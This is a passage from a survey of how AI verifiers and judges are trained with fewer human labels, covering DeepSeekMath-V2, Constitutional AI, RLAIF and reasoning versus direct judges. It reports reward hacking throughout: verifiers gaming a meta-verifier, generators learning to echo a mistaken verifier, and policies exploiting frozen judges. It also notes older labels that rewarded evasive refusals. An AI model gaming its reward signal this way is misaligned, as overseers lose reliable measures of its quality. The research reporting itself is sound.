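A verifier can earn this reward by giving a proof the right grade for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that misses the division, reports a nonexistent error in another step and gives the proof a 0 would still earn the full reward. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's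 reward by the meta-verifier's score, which is 0 if none of the reported faults exist and 0.5 if only some do. They also trained the verifier itself to check analyses in this way.

The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. But these scores came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high scores from it, so some of the gain may be reward hacking.

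The second check also covers only the faults the verifier reports. Under the meta-verifier's instructions, an analysis that finds no faults passes even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the comparison with the expert's grade discourages the verifier from missing errors.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly uses a meta-verifier to reward a 35-billion-parameter model for analyses that match those of experts. The trained verifier outperformed GPT-5.5, but it had the advantage of a rule that accepts a proof only if all eight separate readings approve it.

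### Why admitting a fault pays

The model that writes the proofs, called the generator, starts from the verifier's weights. It writes a proof, followed by an assessment in the verifier's format. Its prompt contains the grading criteria and a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" The verifier then grades the proof and checks the assessment. The reward is

R = F × [ 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m ]

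where s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the generator's own grade, and m is the score for whether the faults in the assessment are real. In the three cases below, the format is correct and m is 1.

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward for the proof | Reward for the assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (1) | Sound (1) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Flawed (0) | Flawed (0) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
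| Flawed (0) | Sound (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the generator can't repair a fatal flaw, it earns 0.24 by reporting the flaw and nothing by claiming the proof is perfect. For a proof with a minor error, which the verifier grades 0.5, the generator earns a total of 0.62 if it assesses the proof accurately and 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. The weights also remove any reason to fail on purpose, because a fatally flawed proof can't earn more than 0.24, while a sound one earns at least 0.76 even if the generator wrongly calls it fatally flawed. The generator therefore earns the most by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

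The assessment matters most on problems the generator can't solve. If it writes four fatally flawed proofs and only the proofs are rewarded, all four get zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from. If the generator admits the flaw in one of them and is rewarded for that, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the response with the admission and −0.58 for each of the others. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that response gets the same advantage as one sound proof among three failures would get if only the proofs were rewarded.

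However, the generator learns to agree with the verifier, which can be wrong. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, the generator earns 1.00 for calling the proof sound and only 0.76 for correctly calling it fatally flawed.

The system is also only partly self-judging, because the verifier keeps a distinct role throughout training. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and then used its weights to initialize the generator. The two models therefore start with the same weights but diverge as the generator trains. For the next round, the researchers combined both skills in one model and initialized the new verifier from it. The generator's grade for its own proof never serves as the proof's reward, whereas in V4 the policy supplies the scores.

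### Whether the self-assessment reward is necessary

Shao and colleagues don't report a run without the self-assessment reward, but a team at NVIDIA later trained a model that way. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely followed DeepSeek's reward design for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but lowered the weight on the self-assessment reward from 0.24 to 0 and raised the weight on the proof's own score from 0.76 to 1. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point above the cutoff for a gold medal. A strong system can evidently do without this reward, but theirs combined three versions of the model, one of which had learned from example proofs with self-assessments attached. The system also used 16 judgments from two of the versions to decide whether to accept a proof.

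Training the model only to write proofs also made it much stricter at judging them, though not clearly better. Moshkov and colleagues tested versions of the model on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were correct. A proof counted as accepted only if the model approved it in all eight of its judgments. The original model accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs and rejected 22.8% of the right ones. After reinforcement learning on proof writing, it accepted 12.4% of the wrong ones and rejected 64.2% of the right ones.

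Other experiments suggest that practice in checking can itself improve problem-solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to check their own solutions with models trained only to solve. In three comparisons, average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 21.7% with checking versus 20.2% with solving, 29.5% versus 28.5%, and 38.4% versus 38.9%. The models trained to check also wrote shorter solutions. This learning may not begin immediately. *FABSVer* (2026), which trains a model to solve and check in a single response, describes an early "free-riding" stage, in which the model presumably earns the reward without really checking, and a later stage in which it has to learn.

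### From expert grades to automatic ones

Shao and colleagues don't give the number of proofs or analyses that experts graded. The figure of 17,503 counts problems, and the experts saw only a sample of the proofs. As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and grading took longer, so the researchers began showing the experts several of the verifier's analyses to help them find faults. They noticed that more readings made it likelier that one would catch a real fault, and that confirming a reported fault was easier than finding one. This led to an automatic procedure:

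1. The verifier analyzes each proof several times.
2. The model checks each analysis that reports faults several times, and the analysis counts only if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade pass, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis reports a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose six of eight analyses approve a proof, the other two give it a 0, and two confirmed analyses are enough to set its score. If the checks confirm the two analyses that gave a 0, the proof gets a 0 despite the six approvals. In SERL, where the majority decides, training would have discouraged the two judgments that identified the mistake.

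If the verifier catches a certain flaw in 20% of its readings, eight independent readings have an 83% chance of catching it at least once. But if it never catches the flaw, the proof becomes a training example labeled "sound". Moshkov and colleagues found such a proof in their own system. All 24 judgments, eight from each version of the model, gave it full marks, although a counterexample refuted its answer. Their model graders also overrated the system's proofs for two problems at the 2026 IMO, giving it a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders did.

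In the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, the automatic procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but give no rate of agreement.

The nearest available figures come from *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a smaller NVIDIA model. It regrades DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the 30 hardest problems in IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems. The grader was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a model whose training, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), included DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method. It gave the proofs an average score of 73.8% over 64 readings, while experts gave them 61.9%. When a single 0 was enough to fail a proof, the score fell to 57.7%. The NVIDIA researchers chose this stricter rule after seeing how generous the average was. Although the stricter total is close to the experts'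 total, the grades for individual proofs may still have differed.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often labels from a different method agreed with human judgments. Three language models judged each proof a total of five times, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. People then checked samples from 30 batches, each with its own combination of problem source, prompt and proof-writing model. Twelve batches failed despite their unanimous verdicts, so agreement between models was not enough to make the labels reliable. In the 18 that passed, the labels matched human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. The process took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 for grading every proof by hand.

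An exact checker can also supply labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels beat those trained on PRM800K, a set of human labels, on four of five benchmarks. It isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from Lean's labels rather than from training on proofs. The flawed examples also all came from one model's mistakes.

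### Competition results and repeated revision

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 analyses. The final generator did all the writing and checking, and experts graded its best proofs. These were the results in November 2025:

| Test | Result |
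|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, gold-medal level |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and partial credit on another, gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate competition | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic problems | 99.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced problems | 61.9% |

The version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO scored 89.0% on the basic problems of IMO-ProofBench and 65.7% on the advanced ones. By March 2026, Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, had reached 91.9% on the advanced problems.

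The expert grades also provide some evidence about how well the model assesses its own proofs. The proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 analyses, and when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its proof.

The researchers tested the effect on revision separately, using 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO. The model wrote a proof and an assessment, read both, and tried again, stopping when it gave itself a 1 or had made eight attempts. A model that always approved its own work would have stopped after the first. The average proof improved substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. They ran this process 32 times for each problem, and the proofs the model graded highest were much better than the average. But DeepSeek's own verifier measured the quality of these proofs, and the generator had learned to predict that verifier's grades,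 so this experiment is weaker evidence than the competition results.

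## How far human preference labels can be replaced

An expert can confirm an error in a proof, so DeepSeek could check its automatic grades before using them in place of human grading in the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training. A preference label is harder to check, because it only records which answer someone liked better. Researchers have still removed human preference labels from training in several ways. There is good evidence that a judge can be trained with fewer labels, much less evidence that it can stay accurate with fewer new labels as the policy changes, and little reason to think that the finished policy can be tested without people.

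### Labels written by a model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness. The Anthropic team started with a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful, and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model criticized each of its answers according to a written principle and then rewrote it. For example, when a user wanted to get into a neighbor's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then criticized this as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The team then trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.

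Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022) replaced human preference labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness. A model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model picked the less harmful one according to one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The paper combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a scalar reward model, which it used for reinforcement learning. People also wrote the principles, 42,496 of the harmful prompts and some worked examples of the labeling task.

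In tests, crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the policy trained on human labels was judged by a newer standard than the one it was trained on. For the tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The workers who produced the older training labels had simply picked the more harmless answer, which often rewarded replies like "I can't answer that".

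Written principles let developers change the goal without collecting new labels. When Bai and colleagues trained a policy too much, it began adding phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to hostile prompts. They rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, a large model that had been trained to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. They then used each reward model to train a policy, starting from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS, and had people evaluate the results.

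| Human evaluation | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Helpful dialogue, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

Model labels worked about as well as human labels on the first two tasks and better on the third, even though the reward model trained on model labels predicted human preferences between summaries less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%). Combining both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone. The researchers estimated that a model label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, not counting the cost of training annotators.

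The researchers also tried a labeler the same size as the policy. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences between summaries only 62.7% of the time. In 56% of pairs, it chose the summary in the same position even after they swapped the order, so they averaged its verdicts over both orders. People still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. A weak judge can evidently provide a useful signal over many examples, as long as its errors aren't all biased the same way.

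Another variant had no trained reward model. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the researchers calculated the reward from the probability P(i) that it gave to each score i:

score = Σ i × P(i)

The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so a 20% probability of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8 gives 7.1. On helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, and people preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 66% of the time. This is an early case of self-judging with a frozen copy, although the judge gave its scores without writing out any reasoning. On summaries, the policy trained directly on the judge's scores beat one trained through a reward model, with labels from a model the same size as the policy, in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after correcting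 for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model had lost some of the labeler's information and had become outdated as the policy changed.

These experiments still relied on human preferences to choose the prompt for the large labeler. The researchers tested several prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled examples per task and used the one whose labels most often matched the human labels. People had also written the Reddit posts that the policy summarized and the example summaries that the starting model imitated.

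### Building pairs with a known winner

A judge can also learn without preference labels if researchers construct pairs in which one answer should be worse. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, did this at Meta with 20,582 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, a model wrote a normal answer. It then changed the prompt slightly and wrote a good answer to the changed version, which served as the worse answer to the original prompt.

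For example, "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" might become "How do I get red wine out of a wooden table?" The advice about the table is well written, so the judge can't reject it for poor style and has to detect that it answers a different question. Directly asking the model for a bad answer led to a lower RewardBench score, 80.7 against 83.8.

The researchers then sampled 15 written judgments of each pair and kept one that picked the intended winner. If none did, they discarded the pair. They balanced the examples so that the winner came first as often as second, and trained Llama 3 70B Instruct to imitate the judgments. The improved judge produced the judgments for the next round, but each round's training started from the original Llama model.

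| Judge, based on Llama 3 70B | RewardBench | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Constructed pairs, five rounds | 88.3 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, four rounds | 87.0 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| Scalar reward model, human labels | 88.8 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

The human labels came from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 examples. In the paper's main comparison, the judge trained on these labels scores only 85.6, but this is after one round of training. After four rounds, the advantage of constructed pairs shrinks to 1.3 points. That advantage comes from difficult chat, while human labels remain better for reasoning.

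The judge improved less on tests of agreement with human choices. Agreement rose only from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, and from 65.5% to 71.0% on held-out HelpSteer2 examples. One likely reason is that the constructed pairs teach a judge to spot an answer that misses the request, which helps little when both answers address it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model that already matches human preferences reasonably well, so it still relied partly on earlier human feedback. They also measured only the judge's accuracy and did not use the judge to train a policy.

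### Extending human labels with a model's own

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Northeastern University in China use a model's labels to add to a large labeled dataset rather than replace it. Their judge writes its reasons before choosing between two answers, but most preference datasets contain only the choice. The researchers therefore first trained a separate model to explain choices, using HelpSteer3, which has 40,500 labeled pairs with comments written by people.

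For each labeled pair, the explaining model writes several explanations. The researchers select the one with the highest score:

score = −log P(explanation, given the pair and label) / log P(explanation alone)

Suppose two explanations each have a log-probability of −40 given the pair and label, but without that context the first has −80 and the second −50. Their scores are −0.5 and −0.8, so the first ranks higher. The formula favors explanations specific to the pair over generic remarks that would fit almost any pair.

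The training then had three stages:

1. The explaining model added reasons to a million labeled pairs, and the judge learned from them.
2. In each of three rounds, the judge labeled 500,000 new pairs by majority vote. The researchers dropped labels with low confidence, the explaining model added reasons, and the judge trained again on all the data.
3. The judge trained on the human-written reasons in HelpSteer3.

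The judge trained on more than a million pairs that came with labels before it trained on the 1.5 million that it labeled itself. At least one of the datasets that came with labels, CodeUltraFeedback, contains a model's judgments, so not all of those labels came from people.

RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences and whether style biases its judgments. JudgeBench covers a range of difficult tasks. All the models below started from Llama 3.1 8B and used the same labeled data.

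| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| Ordinary generative reward model | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| GRAM-R², one reading | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| GRAM-R², 16 votes | 86.1 | 81.6 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.1 and 6.9 points on RM-Bench are for the version with 16 votes, and they fall to 9.7 and 6.5 with one vote. Both sets of gains combine the effects of the unlabeled pairs and the added reasons. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data, accuracy rose most over the first 1.5 million pairs, of which a million were labeled, and less over the last million, which were self-labeled.

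A judge trained this way may need few labels for a new subject. After training on 1,000 labels for science and engineering questions, it was 17.1 points more accurate than a judge trained on those labels alone. But the labels came from HelpSteer3, which the researchers had also used to train the explaining model, so the subject was not entirely new to the system.

The paper reports a score of 83.8% on RM-Bench for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the judge, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the same model at 64.2% in *EnGRICH*. Although they may have run the test differently, the gap is much larger than the gains the method is supposed to produce.

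### What human critiques add

A judge that chooses between two answers can guess right half the time, so, like DeepSeek's proof verifier, it can be rewarded despite faulty reasoning. To address this, Li and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Tencent, asked people for more than preference labels. They trained the judge on critiques in which people explained their preferences. Of their 60,000 labeled pairs, 12,000 had these critiques.

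Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each human critique into a list of key points. The researchers used these lists to train a helper that could write similar lists for pairs without a critique, and a checker that marked whether the judge's critique covered each point correctly, left it out or got it wrong. The quality of a critique is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of correct points, u the number missing and e the number wrong. A critique with three correct points, one missing and one wrong gets 6/9, or 0.67. The judge earns 0 for the wrong choice and 1 + λq for the right one, where λ sets how much the critique counts. A good critique can't make up for a wrong choice, but it earns more than a lucky guess.

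When every judgment in a group is wrong, the judge revises one of them. It is given the key points and what it missed, but not the correct choice. If the revised judgment picks the better answer, it replaces the original, and the group then provides a training signal.

Across seven benchmarks, the average accuracy of a judge based on Qwen3-4B was 62.9% before training, 65.9% after training on labels alone and 69.2% with the full method. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 63.1%, 67.4% and 70.3%. After 100 steps of GRPO with the full method's judge, a small Qwen model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 39.6% to 42.8%, compared with 40.5% using the judge trained on labels alone.

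The researchers also varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000. Accuracy rose with each increase, and even 3,000 critiques helped. But they kept all 60,000 labels in every run, so critiques made the labels more useful without reducing the number needed. A developer also can't tell from the experiment whether to pay for 12,000 critiques or spend the same money on more labels.

### How many labels are enough

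The projects reduced different kinds of human work, and each kept people involved somewhere.

| Project | Preference labels used in training | Other human input |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 135,296 from people, for helpfulness only | Principles, harmful prompts, worked examples |
| RLAIF | None from people in the runs with model labels | Posts, example summaries, labels for choosing the prompt |
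| Self-Taught Evaluator | None in the loop | 20,582 prompts |
| GRAM-R² | More than a million, some from models | Comments on 40,500 pairs |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | Critiques of 12,000 pairs |

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts preferences from a language model's internal activations. With 500 human labels, the probe can label the rest of a dataset for DPO. On a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, training directly on human labels required somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels to outperform this method with 500.

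Improvement began after about 100 labels. But on two other datasets, models trained on the probe's labels only occasionally beat models trained on the original labels. Unlike probes, generative reward models write out a verdict, so these results may not apply to them.

A few human labels can also correct a model's labels. According to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), this works better than simply mixing the two. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, explain how strong the correction should be. A full correction removes the model's average bias, but it adds the noise of a small human sample, and more model labels can't reduce that noise below a certain level. With plenty of model labels, the ideal strength is

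a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B measures how far the model's labels push training in the wrong direction on average, n is the number of human-labeled examples in a batch, and S is the noise in those examples that the model's labels can't help remove. If S/n equals B², then a is 0.5, so the correction is applied at half strength. With four times as many human labels, a rises to 0.8. If the model's labels have no bias, a is 0 and no correction is needed.

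How many human labels are enough depends on the judge's bias, and developers need some human labels to estimate that bias. Frankel and colleagues use such estimates to adjust the correction for bias during training. Their method beat earlier ones when human labels were scarce, but the largest model they trained had only 3 billion parameters.

Some projects replace human labels with the votes of stronger models. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a model to judge stories, using pairs on which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet largely agreed. It uses human judgments only in its first stage. This saves money, but the voting models had presumably learned from human feedback themselves.

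### New labels as the policy changes

A judge that needed few labels at the start may still need new ones as the policy's answers change. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind show how valuable new labels can be. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and collected labels on its latest answers after every 64 prompts. A reward model that estimated its own uncertainty helped choose the most informative pairs of answers.

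With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels of the starting model's answers. Extrapolating, the team expects a million labels to match a billion. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the labels and also graded the results.

This method needs fewer labels in total because it collects them throughout training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a "minimal" set of human annotations but doesn't specify whether DeepSeek added more during training. If labels on recent answers are much more useful than labels on older ones, a small set collected at the start might not be enough for a long run.

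Some evidence suggests that a judge can work for a while without new human labels. In the first self-rewarding loop, the judge did not get worse over two rounds after learning from 1,630 examples based on human rankings. Google's variant without a reward model had none to retrain, and the Self-Taught Evaluator's method could produce new pairs from the current policy at any time. But none of these experiments compared the judge with new human labels of the policy's latest answers over a long run, so they do not show that the judge stayed accurate as the policy changed.

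### Testing without human labels

Even the projects that used the fewest labels in training relied on people for testing. Anthropic collected 18,409 comparisons to evaluate its models, and Google collected about 18,000 ratings. The later judge papers needed fewer new labels because they used benchmarks that people had already labeled.

Some recent studies use a model as the reference instead of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses a large judge trained on the preferences in an existing dataset. Researchers can use it to rate as many new answers as they like, but its ratings can't reveal a preference it has learned incorrectly.

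Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of correct labels needed to measure that model's accuracy. If the measurement takes 1,000 human labels without a judge, it still takes at least 500 with such a judge, however many verdicts the judge gives. This limit will often apply when a model evaluates its own answers.

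## Whether reasoning makes a better judge for training

A reasoning judge writes its reasons before its verdict, and a direct judge writes only the verdict. Writing the reasons can lengthen a judgment from one token to a thousand. DeepSeek expects the reasoning to make V4's scores more robust. There is good evidence that reasoning makes a judge more accurate on fixed sets of answers. It is less clear that reasoning makes a judge a better source of rewards for training, and two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on this.

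### Training a judge on its own reasoning

Most preference labels record a choice without a reason, so a judge can't learn to reason by imitating them. Mahan and colleagues addressed this with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method for training a model on questions with known answers. The model judges a pair of answers and writes out its reasons. The researchers keep the judgment only if the model chose the answer labeled as preferred, train the model on the judgments they kept, and repeat.

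They tried two versions. STaR-SFT trains the model to imitate only its successful judgments. STaR-DPO pairs a successful judgment with a failed one and uses DPO to make the success more likely and the failure less likely. In the ocean animals example, if the label preferred the answer with exactly two species, a judgment that counted the species would be the preferred text, and one that praised the longer list would be the rejected text.

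The judges started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs labeled by a language model. On held-out pairs, the untrained model agreed with the labels 52.3% of the time when it answered directly, barely better than chance, and 67.8% when it reasoned first. Scalar reward models and trained direct judges reached 73% to 74%, and STaR-DPO, which trains the judge to reason, reached 73.9%. Training therefore improved accuracy on familiar data, but reasoning gave trained judges no further gain.

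Reasoning helped on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, STaR-DPO scored 81.9%, the trained direct judge 78.9% and the untrained reasoning judge 77.8%. Most of STaR-DPO's lead over the direct judge came from safety questions.

The differences were larger when the judges trained on UltraInteract, a set of multi-step solutions to math, code and logic problems. On pairs like those in training, scalar reward models scored about 94%, compared with 90.2% for STaR-DPO and 68.8% for the untrained judge. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the Bradley-Terry scalar model did worse than chance, while the trained direct judge scored 70.8%, the untrained reasoning judge 76.6% and STaR-DPO 87.2%. The scalar model had presumably learned features of good UltraInteract solutions that had little to do with quality elsewhere.

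STaR-SFT scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, barely better than the untrained model. Like the first self-rewarding loop, the method seems to need bad examples as well as good ones.

The source of the reasoning also mattered. One judge learned to imitate explanations that a model had written after seeing which answer won. It matched STaR-DPO on familiar pairs but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. Another judge, trained to imitate GPT-4's reasoning, scored only 69.6% on RewardBench but recovered to 78.3% after further rounds of training on its own reasoning. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a judge can learn someone else's reasoning for familiar cases but writes different reasoning for new ones.

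These scores for generative judges come from majority votes over 32 judgments. Voting added 1.6 to 4.9 points, in line with DeepSeek-GRM's gains from repeated sampling. The team didn't train a policy with any of its judges and left reward hacking to future work.

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave an early sign that the gains might not carry over to training. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason at length as a judge, typically for more than a thousand tokens. It scored 75.1% on RM-Bench, compared with about 68% for both a scalar reward model and judges that reasoned briefly. Policies trained with the reasoning judges had length-corrected win rates of 31.6% to 31.9% on AlpacaEval 2, whether the judge reasoned at length or briefly, compared with 27.5% for the scalar model.

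Hong and colleagues think the training prompts were too easy for long reasoning to matter, because the judges with long and short reasoning were almost equally accurate on similar data. The scalar model's lower result is also hard to interpret, because that model scored answers one at a time while the other judges compared them in pairs.

### Direct judges trained better story writers

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested reasoning and direct judges in training runs on creative writing. They began with LitBench, a dataset of paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt, in which the story with more votes counts as the better one. They trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs to pick the better story without giving reasons, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used this model as the reference judge to relabel about 21,800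 other pairs, and trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those pairs.

The direct judges learned to imitate the reference's verdicts. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO, which rewarded each verdict that matched the reference's. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference from 60.0% to 83.2%. STaR raised it only to 60.7%, and imitating the reasoning of an untrained Qwen3-32B raised it to 64.7%.

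The researchers also doubled the reward for correct verdicts when the judge was right in both orders, to encourage consistency. The bonus had almost no effect because GRPO's division by the standard deviation canceled it out.

The reasoning judge agreed with the reference more often than the direct judge did at every size. The researchers then froze the judges and used them to train Qwen3 policies. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared the stories in both orders. The researchers then used DPO to train the policy on the pairs for which the two verdicts didn't cancel out.

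Every ten steps, the researchers saved new stories, and the reference judge compared stories from different runs and stages. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and follow the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale.

The table shows how far the policy trained with the direct judge was ahead at its peak. A negative number means the policy trained with the reasoning judge was better.

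| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge won in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead over all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. In five settings, the whole interval lies above zero, but the intervals reflect only the noise in the stored comparisons, and another training run might have given a different result.

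Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by non-reasoning judges. Larger policies peaked sooner. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320, while the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended. The larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses faster, but the experiment isn't enough to confirm this.

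More training could make a judge less useful. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced a better policy.

### Why accuracy and usefulness can differ

Static accuracy measures how many mistakes a judge makes, but not whether they share a pattern. Suppose two judges each get 20 out of 100 pairs wrong. One makes mistakes at random, so they push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out. The other always prefers a story with a twist ending, so all 20 mistakes push the policy toward twists. As the policy writes more twist endings, the second judge also gets more pairs wrong, which a test on a fixed set of stories can't show. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives a mathematical version of this argument for DPO, but no measurements to show whether it explains the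 results.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that an accurate reward model can still make training slow. If it ranks four answers correctly but scores them 5.03, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00, the rewards hardly differ and the updates are small. A less accurate model with more widely spread scores may train the policy faster. The spread depends on which answers the policy generates, so different starting policies can need different reward models. This can't directly explain the result for stories, because DPO used only which story won each pair, not the scores. GRPO also scales up small differences in reward.

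A judge's accuracy still helps somewhat. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on math problems with frozen judges and found that the judges that were initially better at telling right solutions from wrong ones tended to be fooled less.

### Reasoning judges that won, and what the policy had learned

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale got the opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers, as the reference. It scored, from 0 to 9, answers to a wide range of requests, which produced about 164,000 training examples for Qwen3 judges.

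The direct judges learned to predict the scores. The reasoning judges first imitated the reference's reasoning along with its scores, and then went through GRPO with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference's score)² / 81

A judge receives a reward of 0.99 when its score is one point off and 0.56 when it is six points off. The GRPO stage mostly fixed badly formatted judgments, so the judges had learned most of their skill by imitation.

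The researchers then used the frozen judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows how well several judges agreed with the reference and what happened to the policies. On the agreement scale, 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics written by the reference | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
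| Reasoning, 4B, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation and GRPO | 85.9 | High scores from the reference |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation and GRPO | 89.3 | High scores from the reference |

Agreement with the reference again did not predict how well training worked. The direct 14B judge agreed with the reference more often than the 4B judge that had imitated the reference's reasoning, but policies trained with the direct judge ended up getting top scores from that judge and poor scores from the reference. Larger direct judges only delayed this, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it.

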